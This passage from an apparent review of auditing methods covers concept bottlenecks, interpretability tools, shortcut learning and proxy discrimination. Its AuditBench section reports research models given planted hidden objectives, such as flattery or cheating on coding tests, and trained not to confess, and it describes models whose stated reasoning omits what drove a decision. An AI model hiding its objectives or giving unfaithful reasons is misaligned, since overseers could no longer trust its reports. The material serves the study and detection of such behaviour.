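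Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, looked for leakage on the standard test for these models. The test set has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as "curved beak". The researchers first trained classifiers only on what human annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit, but the bottleneck models must be getting a lot of information from somewhere else.

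The concept embedding model, a popular variant of the concept bottleneck model, keeps a longer internal description alongside each concept score, so some of the information it uses bypasses the scores. It identified the species correctly 77% of the time, while a simple classifier that saw only its scores was correct 70% of the time. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the model on labels specific to each photograph, the figures were 68% and 52%.

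Developers normally give every photograph of a bird species the same concept labels, even if the bird's tail is hidden. A network can then do well by recognising the species and filling in the concepts that go with it, so its concept scores may reflect the species rather than what is visible in the photograph. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted a network to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the share of species that could be worked out from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, about the share that can be worked out from the human annotations. The restriction also made the concept scores less accurate.

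Even then, the scores often came from the wrong part of the bird. The strongest response was near the head 80% of the time for concepts about the head, but near the body only 18% of the time for concepts about the body, because the network was using the head to recognise the species. Labels specific to each photograph changed these figures to 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the body part that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, the score for that concept fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. The decision could change while the stated reasons stayed nearly the same. An auditor can run this check on any bottleneck model, and should do so even when the concept names look reassuring.

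If the named concepts leave out something relevant, leakage may make the model more accurate for good reasons. But an auditor checking for discrimination needs to know whether the leaked information includes a protected attribute, which the concept list can't show.

A further difficulty with bottlenecks for text is that nobody has a ready list of the concepts that matter in a sentence. Ranjbar and colleagues let the model learn its own concepts and name them afterwards from typical phrases. They then delete the concepts that most support a prediction and compare the effect with deleting the same number at random. This tests whether the model uses the concepts, but not whether their names are right. Ranjbar and colleagues warn that automatically generated names can sound plausible even when little evidence supports them.

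### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder produces candidate concepts without anyone having to choose them. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations h from a long list of features c, most of which are zero for any one input:

c = max(0, Wh + b), ĥ = Vc + d

Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on active features:

‖h − ĥ‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

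The list usually has many more entries than there are activations. Each column of V is a direction that stands for one feature. The auditor names a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. If these are all sentences about moving house, the feature may represent a recent move. The auditor can then switch the feature off to see whether the model's loan decisions change.

The list can contain thousands of features, too many for anyone to review carefully. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build a shorter list one feature at a time, choosing each to explain cases where the features already selected fail to match the original model. A few dozen features are often enough. An automated system then names them, for example by editing images to see whether a feature responds to colour or to shape. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the result, because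 even a correctly named feature can be the wrong basis for a decision.

Rotterdam's model could use only the 315 variables on its list, but a neural network may use information that is missing from its list of features. An autoencoder rebuilds the network's activations only approximately, so some of the information the network uses may not be represented by any feature. Finding no feature for ethnic origin is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use that information.

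Sparse autoencoders also did worse than even simple baselines at steering language models in *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025).

### Can an auditor read single neurons?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons, the units of a network, seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

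Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He blames flaws in the old model's design and weak tools for studying it. He reports that after ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, he thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

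In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In one large language model, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that the model had selected for a token, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

Researchers at Anthropic reached a partly similar conclusion by looking at what a neuron adds to the output instead of only at what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron that adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. The topics that activate the neuron seem unrelated, but it contributes the same thing each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts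 at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still spread over many neurons, so changing a single neuron usually didn't make the model get a fact wrong.

Critics mostly doubt how far this goes. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with the same limit of 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, for example 21.5% instead of 37.9% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that how readable a network looks depends on the texts used to study it. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, as *Media Monitor* reports, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside top models.

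Both sides may be right, since a network could consist of readable parts and still be too large to read. Size matters more for an audit, because even if every neuron had a clear description, the auditor would still need to know how hundreds of them in each layer combine into one refusal. Neurons may be more useful when the auditor is looking for something specific. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

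Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to take networks apart completely. Over the past year, it has given priority to work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of particular misbehaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey gives the urgency of this work as the main reason, so the shift doesn't imply that complete decomposition is impossible. But a full list of a large model's criteria is unlikely to be available soon.

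### Shortcuts in medical images

An auditor can only test a network's sensitivity to a concept they have already thought of, however good their examples are. Medical imaging shows how difficult that can be. Early in the pandemic, researchers built networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed in 2021 that such networks relied on features unrelated to the disease, including the left and right markers that radiographers place on X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources, so the networks could get high scores by recognising the source.

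Accuracy fell when DeGrave and colleagues tested the networks on images from other hospitals, which is how such a fault would normally be discovered. But they also warned that a shortcut may work in the new hospitals too, and then testing there would not expose it. As with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, the predictions can be right in the available records for a reason that no doctor would accept.

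In 2023 DeGrave and other colleagues found a way to look for cues that nobody had named in advance. They audited five networks that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin lesions. A generative model altered each picture just enough to change the network's answer, and dermatologists described what was different. Some changes affected patterns of pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also use. Others affected the texture of the surrounding skin or the colour balance of the photograph. A list of medical concepts drawn up beforehand would probably have left out colour balance.

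More recent work audits the concept explanations as well as the predictions. Mollapour and colleagues studied two systems that identify lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc in images of the retina. One outlines these structures, and the other describes images in words. They altered parts of each image, recorded how the concept scores shifted and fitted a surrogate model to the shifts. The outlining system located the concepts better, and the surrogate matched it with an R² of 0.85. The describing system's scores for blood vessels were more faithful to the image, and it was more stable under some of the added image defects. So an auditor could trust the two systems for different concepts, but neither for all of them.

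Mollapour and colleagues list borders, text, logos and camera-specific patterns among the cues that a network can mistake for disease. Tests like theirs work well for listed cues, because the auditor can add or remove a logo, for example, and see how the network's output changes. For other cues, auditors still depend on someone with medical knowledge to notice something odd, as the dermatologists did with the altered photographs.

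## Does looking inside a language model reveal more than asking and querying it?

An auditor can ask the lender's language model why it refused an applicant, which nobody can do with a scorecard. The auditor can also submit made-up applications and work out how much each attribute affects the decision. Both methods need only black-box access, so searching the model's activations for concepts is worth the effort only if it reveals something that asking and querying don't.

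### Reasons the model leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor might treat that text as a list of criteria. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether the list is complete. They had seven models make hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Another language model read 30 applications per task and proposed concepts that might sway a decision. For each concept, the researchers produced two versions of every application, one that promoted the concept and one that removed or reduced it. They called a concept an "unverbalized bias" if it passed two tests:

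- The decision changed in one direction more often than in the other, by more than chance would explain.
- Among the cases where the decision changed, the reasoning cited the concept at most 30% of the time.

In one pair of loan applications, the finances were identical and only a sentence about religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application, citing debt that was too high for the applicant's income, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debt. Neither answer mentioned religion. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

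Most of the unmentioned effects were about this size, between 1.5 and 6 points. Every unmentioned effect of gender favoured women, and every one of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. Two models also preferred loan applications written in a formal tone, which an auditor with a list of protected attributes would not have thought to check. The method can also miss biases, because it tests only the concepts that a language model proposes. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to be biased, they detected 34 of 40 biases.

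Reasoning that mentions a factor can still mislead. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models, but in loan decisions it tended to call them irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as a mention, so if an applicant's background changed the decision anyway, their method would not report it as an unmentioned bias. An auditor who believed the reasoning would wrongly conclude that the background had no effect.

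In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how closely biased reasoning and biased answers go together. They gave five small models questions that invite stereotypes, and had a larger model judge whether the reasoning was biased. The correlation was below 0.6 for all 11 types of bias, so one accounted for less than 36% of the variation in the other. The true link may be stronger, because they coded every wrong answer as biased, including plain mistakes. They also found that inserting unbiased reasoning into the prompt made the answers less biased, so the written reasoning influences the decision.

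An auditor could instead ask the model to predict its own behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) showed models a personal story, asked whether the writer had behaved badly, and added the user's opinion. They then asked each model whether its verdict would change without that opinion. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered yes almost every time, whether or not the opinion had changed its verdict. A much larger Qwen model almost always answered no. After training on thousands of predictions about its own behaviour in other situations, the small model recognised 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, with 9% false alarms.

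But when Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did. They found no sign that a model has better access to its own criteria than an outsider who has studied its behaviour. If models have no such advantage, an auditor might as well study the behaviour directly.

### Estimating weights from designed applicants

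Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, generated 100 candidates with known qualifications for each of 177 US occupations. They wrote eight versions of every résumé, one for each combination of sex, race (black or white) and disability. They then drew 400 pairs of different candidates per occupation, 70,800 in total, and had 29 language models choose whom to hire from each pair.

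For candidates i and j, they fitted the equation

ln [P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = β₁ Δfemale + β₂ Δblack + β₃ Δdisabled + δ · Δqualifications + λ Δposition

where each Δ is the value for i minus the value for j, and "position" is the order in which the two résumés appeared. This is a logistic regression, so the β values can be read like points on a scorecard even though nobody wrote such a card.

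| Attribute | Estimated weight | Times chosen in 100 against an equally qualified opponent | Roughly equivalent to | Human employers in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.119 | 53 | One more year of education | 4% more positive responses |
| Black | +0.079 | 52 | Eight more months of education | 32% fewer |
| Disabled | −0.066 | 48 | Six fewer months of education | 41% fewer |

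These weights are averages over the 20 models that had been through alignment, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and human norms. A woman would have about an even chance against an otherwise identical man with one more year of education. Wang and colleagues also compared ten aligned models with their pre-alignment versions. Alignment made the advantages of women and black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability. It also made the models much more responsive to qualifications.

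Nobody could have detected a preference of 53 to 47 from a single answer, or from a model's stated reasons if those reasons left out sex. But the method finds weights only for the attributes that someone chose to vary. The résumés also stated sex, race and disability outright, and a model may react differently to hints such as dialect, as in the simulated criminal trials. The averages also obscure a difference between models, since some penalised disability while others rewarded it.

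Wang and colleagues also looked inside one model, Olmo-3-32B. They changed a single label on a résumé, for example from non-disabled to disabled, and measured at each layer how far the activations moved towards choosing that candidate. At the last layer, alignment had shifted this measure up for women (+0.267) and black candidates (+0.440) and down for disabled ones (−0.083), which matches the hiring decisions. But averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was positive (+0.049). Disability came last either way, but alignment appeared to harm disabled candidates at the last layer and help them on average. The researchers knew from the decisions which result to expect, but an auditor with only the activations would not have known which to believe.

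### From one hidden objective to 56 models

Auditing methods can be compared fairly only if somebody knows the right answer. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and to conceal that objective. They then challenged four teams to discover it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three teams succeeded. The exercise showed that an audit can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams and one model are too few to tell which tools make the difference, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat it.

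Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of human teams, and tested it on 56 models instead of one. They made each model by planting one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or criticising laws on AI, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also trained every model not to confess, using either a mild method or a stronger one that penalised confessions. The auditor could always chat with the model and sometimes had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each tool.

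Three of the tools change how the auditor queries the model. With prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of a reply. With text completion, the model continues raw text. In the assisted versions, another language model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results at once.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
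|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |

White-box tools, such as sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, helped on only some models. On models trained on documents, with mild training against confessions, they raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same mild training. On models with stronger training against confessions, the success rate was about 4 points lower with these tools than with chat alone. The hardest models to audit combined this stronger training with demonstrated behaviours, and no tool, white-box or otherwise, improved on chat by more than 2.1 points on them.

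Looking inside a model sometimes gave the auditor the hint it needed. With chat alone, the auditor discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, which listed features about regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. But assisted prefilling and assisted text completion, which don't look inside the model, each succeeded in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the auditor discover this, but user sampling did, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work there.

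The query tools were no better than chat until another model operated them, so the comparison isn't purely between inside and outside access. Sheshadri and colleagues also had to filter the white-box outputs heavily because the raw lists were too long and noisy. Even then, the auditor often failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder listed features about the input and output format of programming problems, but the auditor still asked general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might have recognised the clue, so these results measure the tools' usefulness to this auditor rather than how much information they contained.

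### The most that inside access can add

AuditBench did not limit how much the auditor could learn by chatting with the model, so a white-box tool might seem useful only because it prompted a question the auditor could have asked anyway. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) sets up an experiment to rule this out.

They first proved a limit on what inside access can contribute. Let D be the example decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the output of a white-box tool, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible auditor with the given information, then

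0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision to an auditor who already has the examples, the explanation and the new case. The best auditor guesses the more likely answer, so the tool can raise accuracy only by changing the auditor's estimate of how likely "yes" is. The mutual information limits how large that change can be on average.

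If the examples and the explanation already determine the rule, the term is zero and looking inside can't help. Otherwise, the limit allows for improvement even when looking inside adds little information. An improvement of 5 percentage points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 in the formula's units, which is less than 1% of the 0.69 contained in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

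The lower limit of zero applies only if the auditor ignores useless output, which a real auditor may not do. In AuditBench, a steering vector meant to make models more honest reduced the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the steered models generated confessions to faults they didn't have.

### 720 models with known rules

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small language models, each on its own decision rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car described by ten fields. Five fields have two possible values (brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, and new or used condition) and five are numbers (year, horsepower, fuel economy, seats and price). Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four fields. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and the rest learned no explanation.

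The auditor, GPT-5.1, received ten random cases with the audited model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool for those cases. It wrote down the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other cases. The score was the share of those 90 cases in which GPT-4.1's answer matched the audited model's decision.

One model that judged cars had learned to answer yes for used cars and no for new ones. Suppose five of the ten example cars are used. The chance that another two-valued field matches all ten answers or their exact opposites is 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.2%. For a number such as price, the chance that a cutoff separates the five yeses from the five noes is 2/252, or about 0.8%. With four other two-valued fields and five numbers, there is roughly a 5% chance that another one-field rule also fits the examples. So the auditor usually doesn't need to look inside the model, and the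 examples alone gave 94.4% accuracy for one-field rules.

The most successful white-box tool was RelP (relevance patching), which refines the use of gradients, a measure of how strongly the output responds to each part of the input. For a used 2016 BMW, RelP gave condition a score of 7.85, price 6.82 and year 4.80. Condition's score suggests that the rule used it, but price's similar score does not. Across the 80 car models that gave no explanation, condition averaged 9.0 when the rule used it and 2.5 when the rule ignored it, while price averaged 7.3 even when the rule ignored it. An auditor would need these averages to interpret the scores properly, and the auditor in the experiment did not have them.

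Other tools were less helpful for the same BMW. The logit lens, which translates activations into words, showed the decision, "yes", from the middle layers onwards, but not the reason for it. A sparse autoencoder listed features about programming code, artistic expression and legal standards. When the auditor wrote "yes, because" for the model to continue, the model added nothing.

Over all the rules, the average accuracy was:

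| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | **81.8%** | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | **79.7%** | 79.4% | **78.7%** |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points. When explanations were absent or false, the two gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points, and no other white-box tool reliably helped. When explanations were correct, asking the model worked best, though RelP still beat the examples alone by 6 points. The auditors with white-box tools did not also see the explanation, so the table doesn't show how much RelP would add to a correct one.

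In a real audit, nobody knows in advance whether the explanations are correct. Relying on them raised accuracy by almost 9 points in one column and lowered it by 2 in another, while RelP gave about the same accuracy in all three. This is a reasonable argument for inside access, but Zhong and colleagues did not let the auditor choose the cases. An auditor who could choose them would have a simpler check. If the model's explanation for a purchase is the colour of the car, a flip test on colour would show whether that explanation is false.

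They also tried an ordinary program that searched for small decision trees consistent with the ten examples and combined their predictions by voting. It scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones, so knowing the rule's form helped nearly as much as RelP. Adding examples also narrowed RelP's lead over the examples alone, which was about 10 points with only three examples.

No method worked well on rules with four fields, where accuracy ranged from 57% to 61%. Such a tree has 16 endpoints, so ten examples leave at least six of them unseen. RelP was still much better than the examples alone at identifying the fields. It scored 57%, compared with 34%, on a measure that combines the share of named fields that were right with the share of right fields that were named. Using RelP, the auditor could often identify which variables mattered, but not how the model combined them.

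Zhong and colleagues examined why most of the tools failed. For the car models, they calculated how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether the rule used a field, beyond what the field's name and value explained. The share was 56% for RelP, 19% for plain gradients and at most 2% for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders. Gradients show whether the decision depends on the car's brand, while a sparse autoencoder's features show only that the brand is in the text.

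### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Both AuditBench and Pando use models with planted criteria, which could distort the results in either direction. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. For example, if a model has learned to keep a particular word secret, the auditor can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation.

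Planting rules in a model can also damage it and make some tools look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, checked 80 of the Pando car models for side effects. These models scored 86% of what the original model did on a test of general conversation, and 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning was. Retraining them on the same rules with a different method repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most general ability, so its poor results in Pando may partly reflect how those models were trained.

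In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published a study of odd behaviour that arises by itself, rather than being planted, when models answer ordinary requests. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When an automated investigator renamed the two parameters a and b, the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had misled the model. An investigation like this runs 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about $2 in fees for the investigating model.

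The researchers used these experiments to test white-box tools. They gave a predictor, itself a language model, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read activations. Two of these describe activations in words, namely activation oracles, which answer questions about them, and natural-language autoencoders, which summarise them. The third was a sparse autoencoder. The table shows how well the predictors ranked 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts, measured by AUC:

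| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools' outputs usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output described the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

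Sometimes the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. In one case, Gemma had to fetch a streamer's goals from the video site Twitch, but the user had not named a channel. Gemma picked "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had correctly predicted a difference.

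These results fit Pando's better than they seem to. The tools that failed on natural behaviour read activations, and tools that read activations had also failed to recover Pando's planted rules. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradients, the one kind of tool that helped in Pando, so it is unknown whether they would help here. They also excluded steering and other changes to the activations, because these come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict.

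The study could include only behaviours whose cause can be revealed by editing the prompt, a limitation that is hard to avoid. In those cases, an auditor can simply make the edit. White-box tools would be most valuable where no such edit exists, such as when deciding whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test without mentioning it. But in those cases, the auditor also has no known answer to check the tool against.

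## Why can acceptable criteria still produce discriminatory or faulty decisions?

A system may make bad decisions even when an auditor has worked out all of its criteria and found nothing objectionable, because the criteria only partly determine the decisions. This is easiest to see in a scorecard, where a little algebra shows what else the auditor needs to know.

### From weights to a gap between groups

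Take any score that is a weighted sum of k variables:

score = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the constant c is the same for everyone, so it cancels out when the auditor compares two groups:

average score in A − average score in B = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

Here d₁ is group A's average on the first variable minus group B's, and so on for the other variables. These differences depend on the population, so the rule's weights alone aren't enough to calculate the gap.

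Say the lender adds 0.02 for each month at the current address and subtracts 0.5 for each missed payment:

| | Group A | Group B | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average months at address | 60 | 30 | 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 |
| Average missed payments | 1 | 1 | −0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Average score | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The gap comes entirely from time at an address, even though that variable has a small weight. Someone reading the rule would probably worry about missed payments first, because one missed payment offsets 25 months at an address.

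If the scores in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.5, it approves about 58% of group A and 34% of group B. This gap arises even though the rule names no protected attribute. In a town where both groups had the same averages and spread, the same rule would produce no gap.

The formula covers only average scores, but approval rates also depend on the cut-off and the spread of scores within each group. With a cut-off of 2.5, the lender would approve 3.6% of group A and 0.8% of group B. Group B's rate would be less than a quarter of group A's, compared with about 60% at the original cut-off. If both groups averaged 0.1 but one had a standard deviation of 1 and the other 2, the lender would approve 34% of the first group and 42% of the second at the original cut-off.

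### A label that measures the wrong thing

A learned model's weights are the ones that best predict its label, even if that label measures the wrong thing.

US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one that predicted each patient's health costs and treated them as a measure of need. But Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them. As a result, they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

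An accuracy test against the recorded label would not have exposed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. To find the fault, the auditor needs a second measure, in this case how ill the patients were, but may not need it for every patient. The same paper uses the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to test a method for choosing the least biased of several labels, such as total costs or the number of active chronic conditions.

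Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They cautioned that their findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports that Congress asked a federal health agency in 2020 to review algorithms based on race and ethnicity. Such a review could miss a bad label, such as cost, because a model can predict costs without using race.

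A bad label also changes which variables are acceptable. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used synthetic patient data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. They trained one model to predict costs from 150 variables, including past costs and demographics, and another to predict costs from only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, however many places the programme had. It also selected more Black patients.

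They explain the effect with the example of arrests, which courts use as a stand-in for crime. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the police make an arrest for half of all offences in one district and for a quarter in another. Residents of both districts commit six offences on average. Two people with the same arrest record then have different histories, and a sensible forecast lies halfway between each person's own past and the average:

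| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Past offences these imply | 4 | 8 |
| Forecast of offences | 5 | 7 |
| Forecast of arrests | 2.5 | 1.75 |

A model trained on arrests, with district as an input, will rate the first person as the greater risk, although the second will probably commit more offences. Without the district, it would rate them equally, which is closer to the truth.

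Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version for models that are linear in a variable. Suppose the variable is correlated with the label when the other variables are held fixed. If its correlation with the true outcome is then zero or in the opposite direction, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome. An auditor can usually calculate only the correlation with the label, since nobody has a record of undetected crimes. The researchers therefore simulated reoffending for 25,918 real felony cases. Dropping the district improved the predictions under some assumptions about crime and worsened them under others.

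### Weak proxies that add up

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes how variables that each look harmless can combine into a proxy. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites a 2009 study of Facebook that found a strong correlation between a user's sexual orientation and the share of their friends who identified as gay men. A full list of friends can reveal a lot about a user even if each name on it reveals little.

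An artificial example shows how weakly correlated variables can together reveal group membership. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and 25 yes-or-no variables. For each variable, the answer is "yes" for 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and within each group the variables are independent. Each variable has a correlation of only 0.2 with group membership and, used alone, identifies a person's group correctly 60% of the time. But someone who guesses group A whenever most of the answers are "yes" will be right 85% of the time. With 101 such variables, they will be right about 98% of the time, yet a reviewer who removed every variable with a correlation above 0.3 would keep all 101. Real variables overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly as they are added.

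In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) removed applicants' ages from Boston-area mortgage application data and used the remaining variables to predict whether each applicant was older than the local median. She then did the same for marital status. The AUC was 0.84 for age and 0.90 for marital status, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Most of the variables were traditional ones that lenders use to set prices, so she expects newer kinds of data to reveal even more.

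Such figures don't prove that a particular model uses the information, but Gillis points out that using it would often make a model more accurate. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by age or marital status even where these affect the risk of default. A model trained for accuracy will then tend to use other data that correlate with them, and she argues that it can infer a protected attribute more accurately than classic proxies such as postcodes can.

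### Interactions that average curves hide

Opposite effects can cancel out in an average-response curve, which can hide a gap between groups. Suppose the lender's model uses whether an applicant has moved house and whether they have changed jobs in the past year. The model adds points for people who did both, because they may have relocated for work, and for people who did neither, because they are settled. It subtracts points for people who did only one.

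| Past year | Effect on score | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved and changed jobs | +0.5 | 40% | 25% |
| Moved only | −0.5 | 10% | 25% |
| Changed jobs only | −0.5 | 10% | 25% |
| Neither | +0.5 | 40% | 25% |

The curve for moving is flat because half of the applicants have changed jobs and half have not, so the gains and losses cancel out. The curve for changing jobs is also flat. The two groups have the same averages for both factors, since half of each group moved and half changed jobs. Yet group A gains an average of 0.3 points from this part of the model, while group B gains nothing.

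Plotting both variables together would reveal the pattern. Two variables need only one extra plot, but Rotterdam's 315 variables would make 49,455 pairs, and three variables can also interact. Comparing the two groups' actual scores is much quicker and shows the gap, but not its cause. The curves in this example are flat by accident. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, show that a provider can also produce misleading curves on purpose by altering the model's answers mainly for unrealistic cases.

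### A population that changes after the audit

The differences between groups in the first formula can change while the weights stay the same. If rising rents forced people in group B to move more often and their average fell from 30 months at an address to 24, the lender would approve 30% of them instead of 34%. An auditor who reread the rule would miss this change because the rule would be the same one they had already approved.

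Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed such changes using data from 1.7 million operations at hospitals for US military veterans. They trained models on records from 2013, without race as a variable, to predict which patients would die, return to hospital or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They then measured the models' performance by race and by sex every three months from 2014 to 2023.

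For pneumonia, the original model's false positive rate rose for both Black and white patients, but it rose more for Black patients, which widened the gap. Between women and men, the gaps in accuracy and in false positive rates grew in all three models. One other gap between women and men shrank in the pneumonia model, which counts as an improvement in fairness, but it shrank only because predictions got worse for men, the larger group. Men's predicted risks drifted away from the actual rates, which brought the quality of their predictions closer to that of women's.

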